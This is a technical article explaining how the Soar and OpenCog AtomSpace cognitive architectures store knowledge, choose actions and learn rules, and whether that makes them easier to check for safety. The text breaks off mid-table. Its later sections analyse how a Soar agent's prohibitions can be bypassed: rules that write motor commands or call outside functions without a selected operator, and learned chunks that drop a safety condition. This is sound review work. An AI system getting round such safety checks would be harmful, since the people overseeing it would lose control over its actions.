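# Soar and the OpenCog AtomSpace: how two symbolic cognitive architectures work and whether they are easier to check for safety

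## Cognitive architectures and hand-written knowledge

Soar and OpenCog are software frameworks for building artificial agents out of explicit symbols. A Soar agent runs on if-then rules that read and change a store of facts about its current situation. An OpenCog agent stores its knowledge in a large graph, the AtomSpace, and runs programs that search and rewrite that graph. Soar dates from the early 1980s and OpenCog from 2008. The developers of both hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of tasks people can.

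Soar and the OpenCog AtomSpace are both cognitive architectures. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022), written by one of Soar's creators, defines a cognitive architecture as task-independent infrastructure that learns, stores and applies an agent's knowledge. It supplies some memories, a way to decide what to do next and usually a few ways to learn. It leaves methods for specific tasks, such as playing chess or finding a route, to whoever builds the agent.

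Researchers often treat an architecture as a scientific theory of the mind as well. If all of a person's skills and memories run on one fixed mental structure, a program with the same structure should behave like a person in laboratory experiments, including making similar errors and taking similar amounts of time. ACT-R and Soar are the two oldest and most widely used architectures. Psychologists use ACT-R mostly for this kind of modelling, while Soar's developers focus more on building working agents.

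The definition doesn't require symbols, though. Spaun, a cognitive architecture from the University of Waterloo, consists of 2.5 million simulated spiking neurons. Soar and OpenCog hold knowledge in a different form from systems like Spaun, and the safety argument depends on that form.

### The architecture and the program

The Soar manual distinguishes the "Soar architecture", which is the software that all users share, from a "Soar program", which is the knowledge that somebody adds to it for a particular task or set of tasks. Without a program, the architecture cannot solve any problem.

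In the manual's running example, an agent has to stack three blocks on a table, with A on top, B in the middle and C at the bottom. A programmer writes rules that propose possible moves, rules that update the agent's representation of the table after a move, and one rule that detects the finished tower and halts the run. The goal appears only in that last rule. The programmer supplies all of these rules, and the architecture finds which ones match the situation, picks one of the proposed moves by a fixed procedure, and continues until something stops it.

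The same Soar software can drive a robot or a character in a computer game, depending on which rules it is given. According to Laird, people who build Soar agents never touch the underlying C and C++ code, and the agents have no access to it either. The software is to a Soar program, the set of rules it runs, roughly what a spreadsheet application is to a particular spreadsheet, except that a Soar program can add to itself while it runs.

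The architecture is fixed from task to task and throughout a run, but its developers do change it between versions. According to the *Introduction* to the Soar manual, the system originally had one kind of permanent knowledge (rules) and one way of learning. The developers found this insufficient once people applied Soar to varied tasks in complex environments, so they added two more long-term memories and further learning mechanisms.

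The July 2024 release notes from Soar (2024) list, under "breaking changes", a new default setting for chunking, which is Soar's method of turning its own reasoning into new rules. The developers thought the change was unlikely to harm existing projects, and they provided a switch to restore the old behaviour. Still, an agent could learn different new rules after an upgrade even if nobody has edited its existing ones. A safety check of a Soar agent therefore covers the agent's program together with a particular version of the architecture.

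### Symbols, rules, graphs and networks

In this field, a symbol is a discrete token, such as "block" or "on-top", that a program can compare, copy and combine with other tokens. The architecture does not use the word's ordinary meaning, so Soar would behave exactly the same if a programmer replaced "block" with "chandelier" throughout the example.

A rule is an if-then unit whose actions take effect when its conditions match the current contents of memory. A graph is a set of items joined by links. For example, a link meaning "is a kind of" can join "cat" to "animal". A knowledge base is a collection of facts stored in a form like these, sometimes with rules for drawing conclusions from them. WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between their meanings, is a well-known example.

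A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, and no one sets the weights individually. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Today's widely used chat assistants run on language models.

Symbolic AI and neural AI differ most in where a given piece of knowledge is stored. Suppose an agent never moves a block that is already part of the tower. A Soar agent may well have a single rule that rejects such moves, which a person can find, read and delete. In a neural network, the same behavior comes from many weights acting together, and tracing it takes experiments on the network.

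Soar's design rests on the hypothesis, as Laird states it, that there is enough regularity above the level of neurons to capture what the human mind does. If so, a designer can work directly with symbol structures, without modeling neurons.

Soar and OpenCog are symbolic in the sense that their knowledge mostly comes in separate, labelled pieces, but both also use numbers. Soar's numbers influence which memory it retrieves and sometimes which action it picks. Soar also has a component for spatial reasoning that works on images and three-dimensional scenes. OpenCog attaches numbers to its stored statements to record how probable each one is and how much evidence supports it.

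### Where Soar came from and who looks after it

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s. They wanted one system that could work on many tasks by many methods, when most AI programs did one thing. People have used Soar since 1983, and the three men published the full design in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1987. In *SOAR*, a short summary of that article, Murdock and Davies (1997) say its central claim is that a broad range of reasoning abilities can fit inside a single framework in which rules drive a search towards a goal.

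In his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*, Newell argued that psychology should stop producing a separate small theory for each experiment and look for one set of mechanisms that explains them all. He offered Soar as a candidate. Laird still describes Soar as an attempt at a unified theory, although most of the work on it now concerns AI agents. By his count, Soar agents have run on more than 20 real robots, and in computer games and large military-style simulations.

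The Soar Group at the University of Michigan maintains the software and releases it under a permissive open-source licence. The current version is probably 9.6.5, which the manual describes, although the Python package distributed by Soar's developers is numbered 9.6.4 and the project's download page offers 9.6.3. The download page is probably behind because the team is small and busy.

The Soar project is still active. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, recorded a change to the Soar repository on 31 December 2025. Soar's *Publications* page runs into 2026 and includes recent papers on formal verification (proving properties of a program mathematically) and on joining Soar to language models. The programme for the 45th Soar workshop, held in Michigan in May 2025, lists several talks on language-model agents and one on a connector between Soar and a language model (Soar, 2025). The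 community is small, and many of the same people give the talks and write the papers.

### OpenCog and its successor

OpenCog began as the Novamente Cognition Engine, a commercial product owned by the company Novamente LLC. In January 2008 its code became the starting point for an open-source project. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who did much to popularise the term AGI, was the main designer of OpenCog Prime, a specific plan for a human-level mind. The underlying OpenCog framework is more general, so that other researchers can build other designs on it. In 2008 the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence sponsored several of the people working on the code. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about advanced AI, and no longer supports OpenCog.

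According to its project page, OpenCog aims to create AGI through exploration, engineering and basic research. Its developers have worked on finance, genomics, a virtual dog that plays fetch and, with Hanson Robotics, humanoid robots.

The often-repeated claim that more than fifty companies, including Huawei and Cisco, use OpenCog comes from a December 2017 news story about a cryptocurrency token sale by SingularityNET, an organisation that Goertzel helped to found. The story appeared while SingularityNET was raising money, and it is weak evidence of what those companies did with the software then and even weaker evidence of what they do now. On the project page, the maintainers write that the commercial projects don't pay the bills, and they ask for volunteers.

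The same page is frank about which parts still work. The maintainers describe the AtomSpace as active, stable and supported as of 2025, and they name the developer Linas Vepstas as the person to contact. Under the heading "fossils" they put much of what used to sit on top of it:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), the component for drawing uncertain conclusions
- the general rule engine that PLN ran on
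- the attention system, which decided what the agent should think about
- MOSES, which evolved small programs by trial and selection
- the code for Hanson Robotics' robots Eva and Sophia

The maintainers describe these as experiments that taught something but proved unworkable. Nobody maintains them now, although a port of MOSES to the AtomSpace remains among the immature projects.

Most published descriptions of OpenCog cover the complete design from the years when all its parts were in use. The code from that period is now called OpenCog Classic. Its successor, OpenCog Hyperon, is a redesign that SingularityNET is developing around a new programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are stored in the AtomSpace and can rewrite it. Vepstas and a few others still develop the original AtomSpace and do new research on it, also under the OpenCog name.

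### What "hand-built" covers

People call systems like these hand-built, and the word is accurate for some layers and wrong for others.

People wrote Soar's architecture. They also write an agent's starting rules, choose its vocabulary, and decide what counts as a reward, since Soar has no built-in reward and uses rules to create one. Facts about the world go into a separate long-term store, and the agent's builder can type them in or load them in bulk from WordNet or a similar source. The loaded facts were also written by hand, but by other people, and the builder may never have looked at most of them.

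A running Soar agent adds to its hand-written knowledge. Chunking creates new rules, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices based on reward, changes the numbers in some existing rules. Soar also saves a snapshot of the agent's situation at the end of every decision, and the agent can deliberately store new facts. Laird reports agents that have run for 30 days without interruption, and memories that have held millions and even tens of millions of rules, facts and episodes, too many to have been entered by hand. With learning switched on, the rule set after a month differs from the one its author checked at the start.

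Soar's learning has limits, so its agents still depend a good deal on hand-written knowledge. Soar does not learn perceptual categories, so a robot that needs to tell a cup from a bowl must get that ability from another component. Soar agents also don't learn new tasks from scratch. Rosie, an agent that learns games and household chores by talking with an instructor, relies on a large set of rules and facts about language and tasks that its builders gave it beforehand.

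OpenCog divides hand-written and learned parts differently. People wrote the AtomSpace software, the basic types of item it can hold, and the formulas PLN used to compute how far to trust a conclusion. The learned part of the Classic design included the conclusions, their probabilities, and the programs that MOSES evolved. Current research on the AtomSpace includes a project on symbolic learning, which has so far dealt mostly with language.

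Architecture and knowledge are also harder to separate in OpenCog than in Soar. Soar's procedure for choosing an action is compiled code that agents cannot change. OpenCog stores its inference rules in the AtomSpace, in the same format as the facts they apply to, so a program that can edit facts could in principle edit the rules too.

Language models make the term "hand-built" even less exact. Soar's publication list includes a 2025 paper by Yuan and colleagues on using a language model to generate Soar rules from ordinary English. Such a method produces explicit if-then rules that are as readable as any others, but no human wrote them. "Hand-built" is therefore a safe description of the two frameworks and the knowledge people put in at the start. For anything else in a running system, one has to check where each piece came from.

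Storing an agent's knowledge in separate, labelled pieces appeals to people who worry about AI safety because it seems that somebody could read the pieces before the agent acts and remove the dangerous ones. Most of the knowledge in a neural network can't be read and removed this way. But being able to read a rule doesn't mean knowing what thousands of rules will do together after a month of learning. Does explicit structure make a system easier to reason about for safety, and if so, how much of that advantage remains as the system learns and grows?

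## How Soar stores a situation and chooses an action

A Soar agent stores information about its current situation in working memory, which holds sensor readings, intermediate conclusions, goals and the step the agent is carrying out. In a small example, the contents of working memory fit on a page, so a reader can follow a complete decision by hand and see what a rule against a dangerous action does and doesn't prevent.

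### Triples and the graph they form

Working memory consists of working memory elements, each a triple of an identifier, an attribute and a value. The identifier is an internal label, such as B1, that Soar generates as it runs. All the triples that begin with the same identifier make up one object. The attribute names a property of the object, and the value is the value of that property. For example, (B1 ^name A) records that object B1 has the name A, with the caret marking the attribute. A value can be a constant, such as A or 3.5, or the identifier of another object.

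The blocks world in the Soar manual, where an agent has to stack A on B on C, needs only a couple of dozen triples. Laird (1995), in *Blocksworld Soar Rules*, wrote the program that the manual still uses. One of its rules builds the starting position, with all three blocks on the table. Two more rules work out which things are clear, meaning that there is room to put a block on them. Working memory then holds the following, apart from a few triples that the architecture adds for its own use:

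```
(S1 ^problem-space blocks)
(S1 ^thing B1)  (S1 ^thing B2)  (S1 ^thing B3)  (S1 ^thing T1)
(S1 ^ontop O1)  (S1 ^ontop O2)  (S1 ^ontop O3)

(B1 ^type block)  (B1 ^name A)      (B1 ^clear yes)
(B2 ^type block)  (B2 ^name B)      (B2 ^clear yes)
(B3 ^type block)  (B3 ^name C)      (B3 ^clear yes)
(T1 ^type table)  (T1 ^name TABLE)  (T1 ^clear yes)

(O1 ^top-block B1)  (O1 ^bottom-block T1)
(O2 ^top-block B2)  (O2 ^bottom-block T1)
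(O3 ^top-block B3)  (O3 ^bottom-block T1)
```

S1 is the state, the object that represents the whole current situation. The triples form a graph in which identifiers are nodes, attributes are labelled arrows, and constants are end points. The architecture deletes any object that can't be reached from a state by following the arrows. For example, if a rule removes (S1 ^ontop O2), the architecture also deletes the two triples that describe O2.

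The program represents "A is on the table" as a separate object, O1, with a top and a bottom. A programmer could have written (B1 ^on T1) instead. Either format works, but a rule written for one will never match the other, even though both mean the same thing.

### Four kinds of rule

When all of a rule's conditions match working memory, the rule "fires", meaning that Soar carries out the rule's actions. Most rules contain variables, because identifiers can differ from run to run and so can't appear in a rule.

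Laird's program has a single rule for suggesting moves. It proposes moving X onto Y if X is a clear block, Y is some other clear thing, and X is not already on Y. In the starting position this rule matches in six ways, so it fires six times, proposing A onto B, A onto C, B onto A, B onto C, C onto A and C onto B. It proposes no move to the table because every block is already there. Each proposal is an operator, Soar's term for a candidate step of thought or action.

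Proposal rules like this one are one of four kinds of rules. Elaboration rules derive facts about the situation, such as that a block with nothing on it is clear. Evaluation rules create preferences, which are statements for or against selecting a proposed operator. Application rules carry out the operator Soar has selected by changing working memory or writing a command for a robot's motors. Soar determines a rule's kind from its structure, so programmers don't declare it.

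Laird contrasts this arrangement with rule-based systems that choose one rule per cycle and fire it. In those systems, each rule combines the decision to act with the action itself. Soar instead fires every matching rule in parallel and chooses only among operators. A programmer can therefore add a rule against an action without changing the rules that propose it. This is convenient for safety work because the programmer needn't understand every reason the agent might have for the action.

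A rule fires only once for each match. To keep track, Soar gives every triple a serial number that rules can't read. A triple that disappears and comes back gets a new number, so it counts as new. Builders of simulated worlds sometimes exploit this. *Part III* of the Soar tutorial explains an example from TankSoar, a tank game used for teaching. The sensor for blocked squares refreshes after every move, even if its readings stay the same, so the old proposal to move forward lapses and a new one appears.

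### Results that lapse and results that last

Soar keeps what an elaboration, proposal or evaluation rule adds only while that rule still matches. Laird gives the example of a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward when nothing blocks its path. When an object comes within range, the rule stops matching and Soar withdraws the proposal without needing another rule to cancel it. In the blocks world, Soar likewise removes (B3 ^clear yes) once something stands on C.

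The effects of application rules have to last longer. Once B is on C, C is no longer clear, so the proposal to move B there lapses because it required C to be clear. If B's new position lapsed too, the move would be undone. Soar therefore keeps whatever an application rule adds until another rule removes it or it loses its connection to the state. The manual calls the temporary kind of support i-support (for "instantiation") and the lasting kind o-support (for "operator").

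Soar gives a rule's results o-support, which makes them last in working memory, if the rule tests for the currently selected operator and doesn't propose one itself. A programmer can override this with a flag that lets a rule make lasting changes even when no operator is selected. In *disappearing input*, a page of advice for Soar programmers, Marinier uses the flag to copy short-lived messages before they vanish, but notes that it is generally considered a hack. The manual also discourages using it.

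### The decision cycle

Soar runs in cycles, each with five phases:

1. Input. New sensor data enters a part of working memory called the input link.
2. Proposal. Elaboration, proposal and evaluation rules fire, and lapsed results disappear.
3. Decision. The fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator, or establishes that it can't.
4. Application. The rules that apply the selected operator fire.
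5. Output. Soar passes any new commands from another part of working memory, the output link, to the motors or the simulated world.

The proposal phase usually takes several rounds, because one rule's results can make another rule match. In Laird's program, the starting position appears in the first round, the "clear" triples in the second, the six proposals in the third, and the preferences about them in the fourth. The order in which rules fire within a round makes no difference. The phase ends when a round leaves the set of matching rules unchanged, a condition the manual calls quiescence. Soar decides only after that, so every matching rule has normally fired before the decision.

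A badly written rule can keep the phase going forever. For example, a beginner might write "if there is no value, set the value to 0". The rule fires and sets the value, so it no longer matches. Soar then removes the value, and the rule matches again. According to SoarTech's programming advice page *default values*, Soar by default stops after 50 rounds in a row, prints a warning and moves on to the next phase. Soar can then make a decision before the rules have settled.

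Soar also applies the selected operator in rounds. After each round, Soar checks whether it would still select that operator. If not, it drops the operator immediately but doesn't choose a replacement until the next decision.

### From many candidates to one operator

Soar stores preferences in a separate memory. Rules can check which operators other rules have proposed, because those proposals also appear in working memory, but they can't test any other preference. In the manual's printout of the state after the first blocks-world decision, operators O4 to O9 each appear with a plus sign, which marks them as proposals. O7 also appears a second time without a plus sign because Soar has selected it, according to the Soar chapter on syntax.

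The decision procedure goes through the preferences in eight steps, always in this order:

1. Require test. If exactly one operator has a "require" preference, and no rule prohibits it, that operator wins at once. If rules require more than one operator, or require one that another rule prohibits, Soar reaches an impasse, meaning that its knowledge doesn't settle what to do.
2. Acceptable collection. If no operator is required, Soar gathers every operator with an "acceptable" preference, which is what a proposal rule creates.
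3. Prohibit filter. Soar removes every candidate with a "prohibit" preference.
4. Reject filter. Soar removes every candidate with a "reject" preference.
5. Better/worse filter. Soar removes any candidate that is worse than another remaining candidate. If two are each better than the other, both go, and if that leaves none, Soar reaches an impasse.
6. Best filter. If any remaining candidates have a "best" preference, Soar removes the others.
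7. Worst filter. Soar removes candidates marked "worst", unless all of them are.
8. Indifference test. If the remaining candidates are all mutually indifferent, Soar picks one, by default at random. If not, it reaches an impasse.

From the fourth step on, the procedure stops as soon as one candidate is left, and Soar selects it. If the reject filter leaves no candidates, Soar reaches an impasse.

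The order produces some results that a programmer might not expect. An operator that is "better" than a "best" one beats it, because Soar applies the comparison first. According to the manual, this is counter-intuitive but justified because knowledge about two operators should outweigh knowledge about one. More important for safety, "reject" and "prohibit" look like synonyms and have the same effect in most decisions, but a "require" preference overrides "reject". If an operator is both required and rejected, Soar selects it at the first step, before checking the rejection, so a programmer who wants a firm ban has to use "prohibit".

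Soar uses numeric preferences only at the eighth step, where they can make one indifferent operator more likely to be picked than another. Reinforcement learning adjusts these preferences, but no learned value, however high, can bring back an operator that an earlier filter has removed.

Marinier, in *General guidance*, calls the decision procedure "not very sophisticated", which makes an agent easier to check. The first seven steps don't add up scores or make trade-offs, so anyone with the list of preferences can work through them on paper. In the eighth step, Soar may have to sum or average several numeric preferences for the same operator, and the final choice can be random.

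### One decision in the blocks world

Laird's program has only one evaluation rule, which marks every move as indifferent. All six proposals therefore remain at the last step, and Soar picks one at random. The agent keeps moving blocks this way until they form the right tower, and then the goal rule halts it. The three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, and if every available move is equally likely, the agent takes 45 moves on average to finish a tower that could be built in two.

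Four extra evaluation rules are enough to fix this:

- Reject any move that puts C on another block, since C belongs at the bottom.
- Make moving A onto C worse than moving B onto C.
- Mark a move as best if it puts a block directly on the one it should rest on in the finished tower.
- Mark moving A onto B as worst while B is not yet on C, because A would only have to come off again.

With these rules added, the first decision goes as follows. "A→B" means moving A onto B.

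| Step | Effect of the preferences | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Require | No operator is required | None collected yet |
| Acceptable | All six proposals enter | A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A, C→B |
| Prohibit | No operator is prohibited | The same six |
| Reject | C→A and C→B drop out | A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C |
| Better/worse | A→C drops out, as worse than B→C | A→B, B→A, B→C |
| Best | B→A drops out, as it isn't best | A→B, B→C |
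| Worst | A→B drops out | B→C |

B onto C wins at the seventh step and Soar never reaches the indifference test. Without the rule about "worst", two candidates would have gone through to that test, and Soar would have tossed a coin between the right opening move and a useless one. (An operator can be both best and worst. The "worst" mark then counts only against other operators marked best.)

Two application rules now fire in the same round. One removes the record that B is on the table, and the other creates an object with B as its top and C as its bottom. The triple (B3 ^clear yes) lapses, and so does every proposal to move C or put something on it. In the next cycle the agent has three possible moves: A onto B, B onto A, and B back onto the table. Only A onto B is marked best, and it is no longer marked worst because B is now in place. Soar selects it at the sixth step. This move completes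 the tower, and the goal rule stops the run after two moves.

In the original program the goal is in one rule, but in the improved version the evaluation rules also contain parts of it. If someone edited only the goal rule, to ask for C on B on A, the agent would keep building the old tower and never stop. The manual mentions a cleaner alternative, which is to store the goal as triples in working memory so that rules can compare the blocks against it.

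### Adding a prohibition

Suppose a camera reports a crack in block C, and a programmer adds a rule that prohibits putting anything on a cracked block. In the starting position, the rule matches two of the six proposals, A onto C and B onto C, and Soar removes both at the third step. It removes B onto C even though that proposal is also rated "best" and better than a rival, because Soar applies those preferences later, and only to the remaining candidates.

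The "reject" filter then removes the two moves of C, and the "best" filter picks moving A onto B over moving B onto A. On the next cycle, the only permitted move is to put A back on the table. The agent obeys the prohibition but makes no progress, because it keeps moving A on and off B until someone stops it.

Soar never selects an operator while a prohibit preference for it is in force. This follows from the eight steps, because an operator can win in only two ways. If it wins at the require test, it has no prohibit preference, because the test checks for one. If it wins later, it has already passed the prohibit filter, since no step after the filter adds a candidate. The argument doesn't depend on how many other rules the agent has or where they came from. A rule learned through chunking can add preferences in favour of the operator, but those preferences can't get it past these checks.

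A "require" preference can't override a prohibition either. Suppose another rule requires moving B onto C because the tower is impossible without it. In the require test, Soar then finds an operator that is both required and prohibited, so it selects nothing. This is a constraint-failure impasse, and according to the manual, no additional preference can resolve it. The manual's chapter on syntax includes a rule that prints a message and halts the agent if this impasse occurs at the top level.

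Halting is one programmer's choice. By default, Soar instead creates a substate, a workspace for resolving the impasse. Reasoning there can end the conflict by making one of the two preferences lapse, either the requirement or the prohibition.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers the decision procedure and leaves open whether the prohibit preference will exist when it is needed.

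Soar prohibits an action only if someone has written a rule against it and the rule's conditions match. Our rule covers only cracked blocks. If C is intact but slippery, or if the camera software records the damage as (B3 ^condition cracked) when the rule looks for (B3 ^cracked yes), Soar creates no prohibition and B goes onto C. Neither a missing rule nor a rule that fails to match produces an error message, so the two look the same from outside. Soar also withdraws a prohibition, like any other preference, as soon as its conditions stop holding, so if the camera fails to detect the crack for one cycle, the prohibition is lifted for that cycle.

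The sensor data has to be right as well. In TankSoar, a tank that drives into a blocked square stays where it is and loses 100 of its 1,000 health points. The tutorial's agent proposes moving forward when its sensor reports that the square ahead is open. A programmer could add a rule that prohibits moving forward when the sensor reports a blocked square, but a false "open" reading would trigger the proposal and also keep the prohibition from applying. A second sensor would protect the tank much better than a second rule that reads the same sensor.

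Missing data is easier to guard against than false data. Soar rules can test for the absence of a triple, so a programmer can prohibit putting a block on anything that lacks a triple marking it as sound. The agent then does nothing when information is missing. The rule is also safer if it reads the input link directly instead of a copy. According to the manual, data on the input link stays until the input system removes it, but any application rule can delete an ordinary triple in working memory, including one that a prohibition depends on.

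Timing can also cause trouble, though probably less often. If the proposal phase hits the limit of 50 rounds, a prohibition may be absent at the moment of decision because it depends on a triple that keeps appearing and disappearing. An operator's own first changes can also trigger the prohibition. Soar will then drop the operator, but the results of applying it persist, so a motor command written in the first round should still go out in the output phase.

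Soar prohibits operators, but an operator's effects depend on which application rules match it. Marinier warns about agents in which two goals each have an operator called "init". Unless the application rules also check the goal, selecting either operator triggers both sets of effects. Similarly, a harmless operator could share a name with a prohibited one and trigger the changes that the prohibition was supposed to prevent. The eight steps would still work correctly, because Soar would have selected a permitted operator.

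Each of these conditions concerns what the agent's rules and inputs do over a whole run, so inspecting one decision can't confirm them. One way to try to confirm them is model checking, which searches all the states that a model of a program can reach.

### Commands without an operator

The prohibition has a larger gap, because the decision procedure controls an agent's behaviour only if every action goes through an operator. In Laird's account, actions normally go through one. For example, the agent selects the operator "move forward", and an application rule then writes the motor command.

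Soar does not enforce this. Any rule that can refer to the output link can add triples to it. The outside program that drives the motors reads whatever is on the link after the output phase, as Soar's *SML Output Link Guide* describes, without checking the selected operator. The manual's example of an output rule tests for a selected operator, but the manual's account of output doesn't require such a test.

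Marinier gives a working example of a rule that acts without an operator. Once the agent has finished with a message, the rule writes a command to delete it. "This could have been done with an operator, but there's no need," he comments, adding that one advantage is that the command lapses when the message disappears. The technique is harmless here and convenient for programmers. But in TankSoar, where agents act by adding to the output link, the same kind of rule could fire a missile whenever an enemy appeared ahead. No operator would be proposed, so a rule prohibiting the "fire" operator would have no effect.

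Rules can also bypass the output link. The `exec` action lets a rule call any outside function that the agent's builders have registered with Soar. If one of those functions moves a robot arm, the arm moves as soon as the rule fires, which may happen in the proposal phase, before Soar has chosen what to do next.

A Soar rule can issue a motor command without a selected operator, so a prohibition is reliable only if the programmer carefully controls which rules produce output. The TankSoar tutorial shows a good way to do this. Its operators carry a description of the action they stand for, and a few general rules copy that description from the selected operator to the output link. If no other rule writes to the output link or calls an outside function, a reviewer needs to check only those few rules to know that every command passed through the decision procedure.

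A reviewer could begin by searching the program for every mention of the output link and every call to `exec`, which is quick even in a large agent. But this search can miss some rules that write motor commands. Marinier recommends that an operator carry the identifier of the object to change and the name of the attribute to write, and that a general-purpose application rule use them to make the change. He concedes that it may not be obvious what such rules modify. If an operator carries the identifier of the output link, the rule writes motor commands without containing the words "output link". To find out whether that can happen, the reviewer has to work out which values could reach the rule while the agent runs.

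## How Soar handles missing knowledge and learns new rules

Soar can add rules while it runs, so a reviewer who finds every rule that can write a motor command has checked only the rules that exist at the time. When its existing rules don't settle a decision, Soar reasons about the decision and can build new rules from that reasoning. The new rules don't always match the reasoning exactly.

### Three ways to get stuck

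Laird lists three types of impasse:

- State no-change: no rule proposes an operator.
- Operator tie or conflict: rules propose several operators, and the preferences either don't single one out or contradict each other.
- Operator no-change: the same operator stays selected from one decision to the next, usually because the agent has no rules for carrying it out. This also happens when an action takes time, such as a robot arm that is still moving, and then the agent normally just waits.

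Soar responds to every impasse by creating a substate, a new state in working memory linked to the state that got stuck, its superstate. The substate has its own operators and preferences. Rules match there as they do in any other state, and they can read everything in the states above it. After a state no-change, the agent needs to come up with an operator in the substate, and after a tie it needs a preference that breaks the tie. After an operator no-change, it usually does the operator's work in smaller steps. In Laird's example, an operator for moving a block breaks down into picking up and putting down, and picking up breaks down into moving the gripper above the block, lowering it and so on.

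An impasse can also occur within a substate, which produces a stack of states. Changes in the outside world can affect any state in the stack. If an agent is working out which of several blocks to move and someone takes away all but one, Soar can make the choice in the top state without the substate. It then ends the impasse and deletes the substate, keeping only what the substate had already added to higher states.

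### Looking ahead to break a tie

Take the blocks world again, but start with B already on C and A on the table, and delete the rule that marks every move as indifferent. Soar now has three proposals, O4 (A onto B), O5 (B onto A) and O6 (B onto the table), and nothing to choose between them. The substate, S2, includes these triples:

```
(S2 ^superstate S1)
(S2 ^impasse tie)
(S2 ^item O4)  (S2 ^item O5)  (S2 ^item O6)
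```

A programmer has to supply the rules that make the agent look ahead, because the architecture doesn't include them, but the same rules can serve many tasks. One of these rules matches the "item" triples and proposes an operator called evaluate-operator for each tied move. Suppose other rules make the agent try O5 first and O4 next.

No rule carries out evaluate-operator directly, so selecting it causes an operator no-change impasse and a further substate, S3. There, rules copy the positions of the blocks from S1, make the move on the copy while the real blocks stay in place, and compare the outcome with the finished tower. O5 puts B on A, which is wrong, so the rules record a failure in S2. O4 completes the tower, so they record a success. A rule in S2 then turns the success into a "best" preference for O4 in S1. The decision procedure can now select O4, and Soar deletes both substates.

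In a harder problem, ties would also arise in S3, and the agent would search several moves deep. Without learning, the agent would repeat the whole search the next time it reached the same position.

### How Soar turns the search into a rule

The "best" preference in S1 is a result, meaning something that reasoning in a substate has added to a higher state. With chunking on, Soar builds a rule as soon as a result appears. The record of success that S3 passed up to S2 is also a result, so Soar builds a separate rule for it. The Soar manual's chapter on chunking, *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, describes the current method, explanation-based behavior summarization (EBBS).

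While the agent is still reasoning, Soar gathers the information it needs to learn a new rule. Each time an existing rule fires in a substate, Soar records which triples the rule matched, which parts of the rule were variables, and what tests the rule placed on those variables.

When the result appears, Soar works backwards through these records. The preference for O4 came from a rule that tested the record of success. That record belongs to a substate, so Soar goes on to the rule that created the record, which tested three positions on the copy: A on B, B on C, and C on the table. The first came from the imagined move, and so from the description of O4. The other two came from S1. Whenever Soar reaches a triple in the higher state, it stops tracing, and that triple becomes a condition of the new rule. The rule includes nothing from the failed trial of O5 because the success didn't depend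 on it.

Soar then generalises the chunk by replacing identifiers such as B1 with variables, using the same variable wherever the original rules referred to the same object. A constant stays a constant if some rule in the trace tested for exactly that value. Soar also carries over other tests, so if one of the rules required a number to be less than 7, the chunk requires it too.

Finally, Soar tidies the conditions, checks that the rule is legal and not a duplicate, and adds it to the agent's other rules. In a slightly simplified form, the rule from this example looks like this:

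```
sp {chunk*prefer-A-onto-B
   (state <s> ^problem-space blocks
              ^operator <o> +
              ^ontop <r1>
              ^ontop <r2>)
   (<o>  ^name move-block
         ^moving-block <x>
         ^destination <y>)
   (<x>  ^name A)
   (<y>  ^name B)
   (<r1> ^top-block <y> ^bottom-block <z>)
   (<z>  ^name C)
   (<r2> ^top-block <z> ^bottom-block <t>)
   (<t>  ^name TABLE)
   -->
   (<s> ^operator <o> >)}
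```

In English, the rule is that if an operator would move A onto B, B is on C, and C is on the table, then that operator is best. The final ">" is Soar's sign for a "best" preference. The next time this position comes up, the rule fires in the proposal phase and there is no tie. The rule Soar learned is a narrower version of one the programmer wrote by hand in the improved program.

The chunk keeps the names A, B and C as constants because the goal rule tests for them. It therefore contains part of the goal, as the hand-written evaluation rules did, and will keep recommending A onto B after someone edits the goal rule. In this case, however, the rule causing the problem is one that Soar learned rather than one a person wrote. Storing the goal as triples in working memory helps here too, because chunks then test those triples and stop matching when the goal changes.

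How far Soar generalises the rules it learns greatly affects how much there is to review. The manual compares an arithmetic agent under two versions of the architecture. Soar 9.4 learned 1,263 rules, each about particular digits, such as taking 7 from 0 when the next column is also 0 and the one after that is 5. Soar 9.6 learned 8 rules that cover the same work with variables. Eight rules are far easier to review, but each takes more effort to understand, since the reader has to work out which digits its variables and inequalities allow.

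### How a chunk can skip a prohibition

Soar can learn any kind of rule through chunking. A tie impasse usually leads to an evaluation rule, and a state no-change impasse usually leads to a proposal rule. An operator no-change impasse leads to an application rule, and in this case learning can undermine a ban.

The Soar manual shows a chunk from a blocks-world agent with a gripper. The agent had selected the operator pick-up but had no rule for carrying it out. In the substate, it selected a smaller operator, move-gripper-above, and a rule wrote the matching command to the output link. Soar compressed five rule firings into a chunk with 14 conditions and 2 actions. The chunk requires, among other things, that pick-up is the selected operator, the gripper is raised and empty, and the target block is clear. Its actions write the motor command. None of its conditions refers to move-gripper-above,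 which existed only in the substate.

The agent might also have a rule that prohibits move-gripper-above when a person's hand is near the block. Before the agent learns the chunk, this rule works because Soar removes the operator at the prohibit filter. If the agent learns the chunk while no hand is in view, the chunk has no condition about hands. From then on, the chunk sends the command as soon as the agent selects pick-up, even if a hand is near the block. Soar still never selects a prohibited operator, but the agent can now move the gripper without selecting move-gripper-above.

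By default, chunking ignores the preferences that decided between operators in a substate. According to the manual, these preferences can affect whether some agents' answers are right, although the traditional assumption was that they only help an agent find an answer faster. The `add-osk` setting makes Soar trace back through the preferences that mattered, but it is off by default because it takes extra time and not every agent needs it. It probably wouldn't help with the hand, because it adds the reasons behind preferences that existed, and there was no prohibition to trace when no hand was in view.

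Banning pick-up instead leads to the same problem if pick-up is itself a step in moving a block, because Soar can compress that layer as well. It is safer to make the rule that proposes move-gripper-above require that no hand is present. When a rule tests that something is absent from the higher state, Soar copies the test into the chunk, so this condition is more likely to survive learning than a separate ban, although a separate ban is easier to add.

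### Other ways a chunk can be wrong

The manual defines a chunk as correct if it produces exactly the results that the original reasoning would have produced. A chunk is over-general if it can apply in situations where that reasoning would never have taken place. Besides missing preferences, the manual lists these sources of error:

| Source | What goes wrong | What the manual offers |
|---|---|---|
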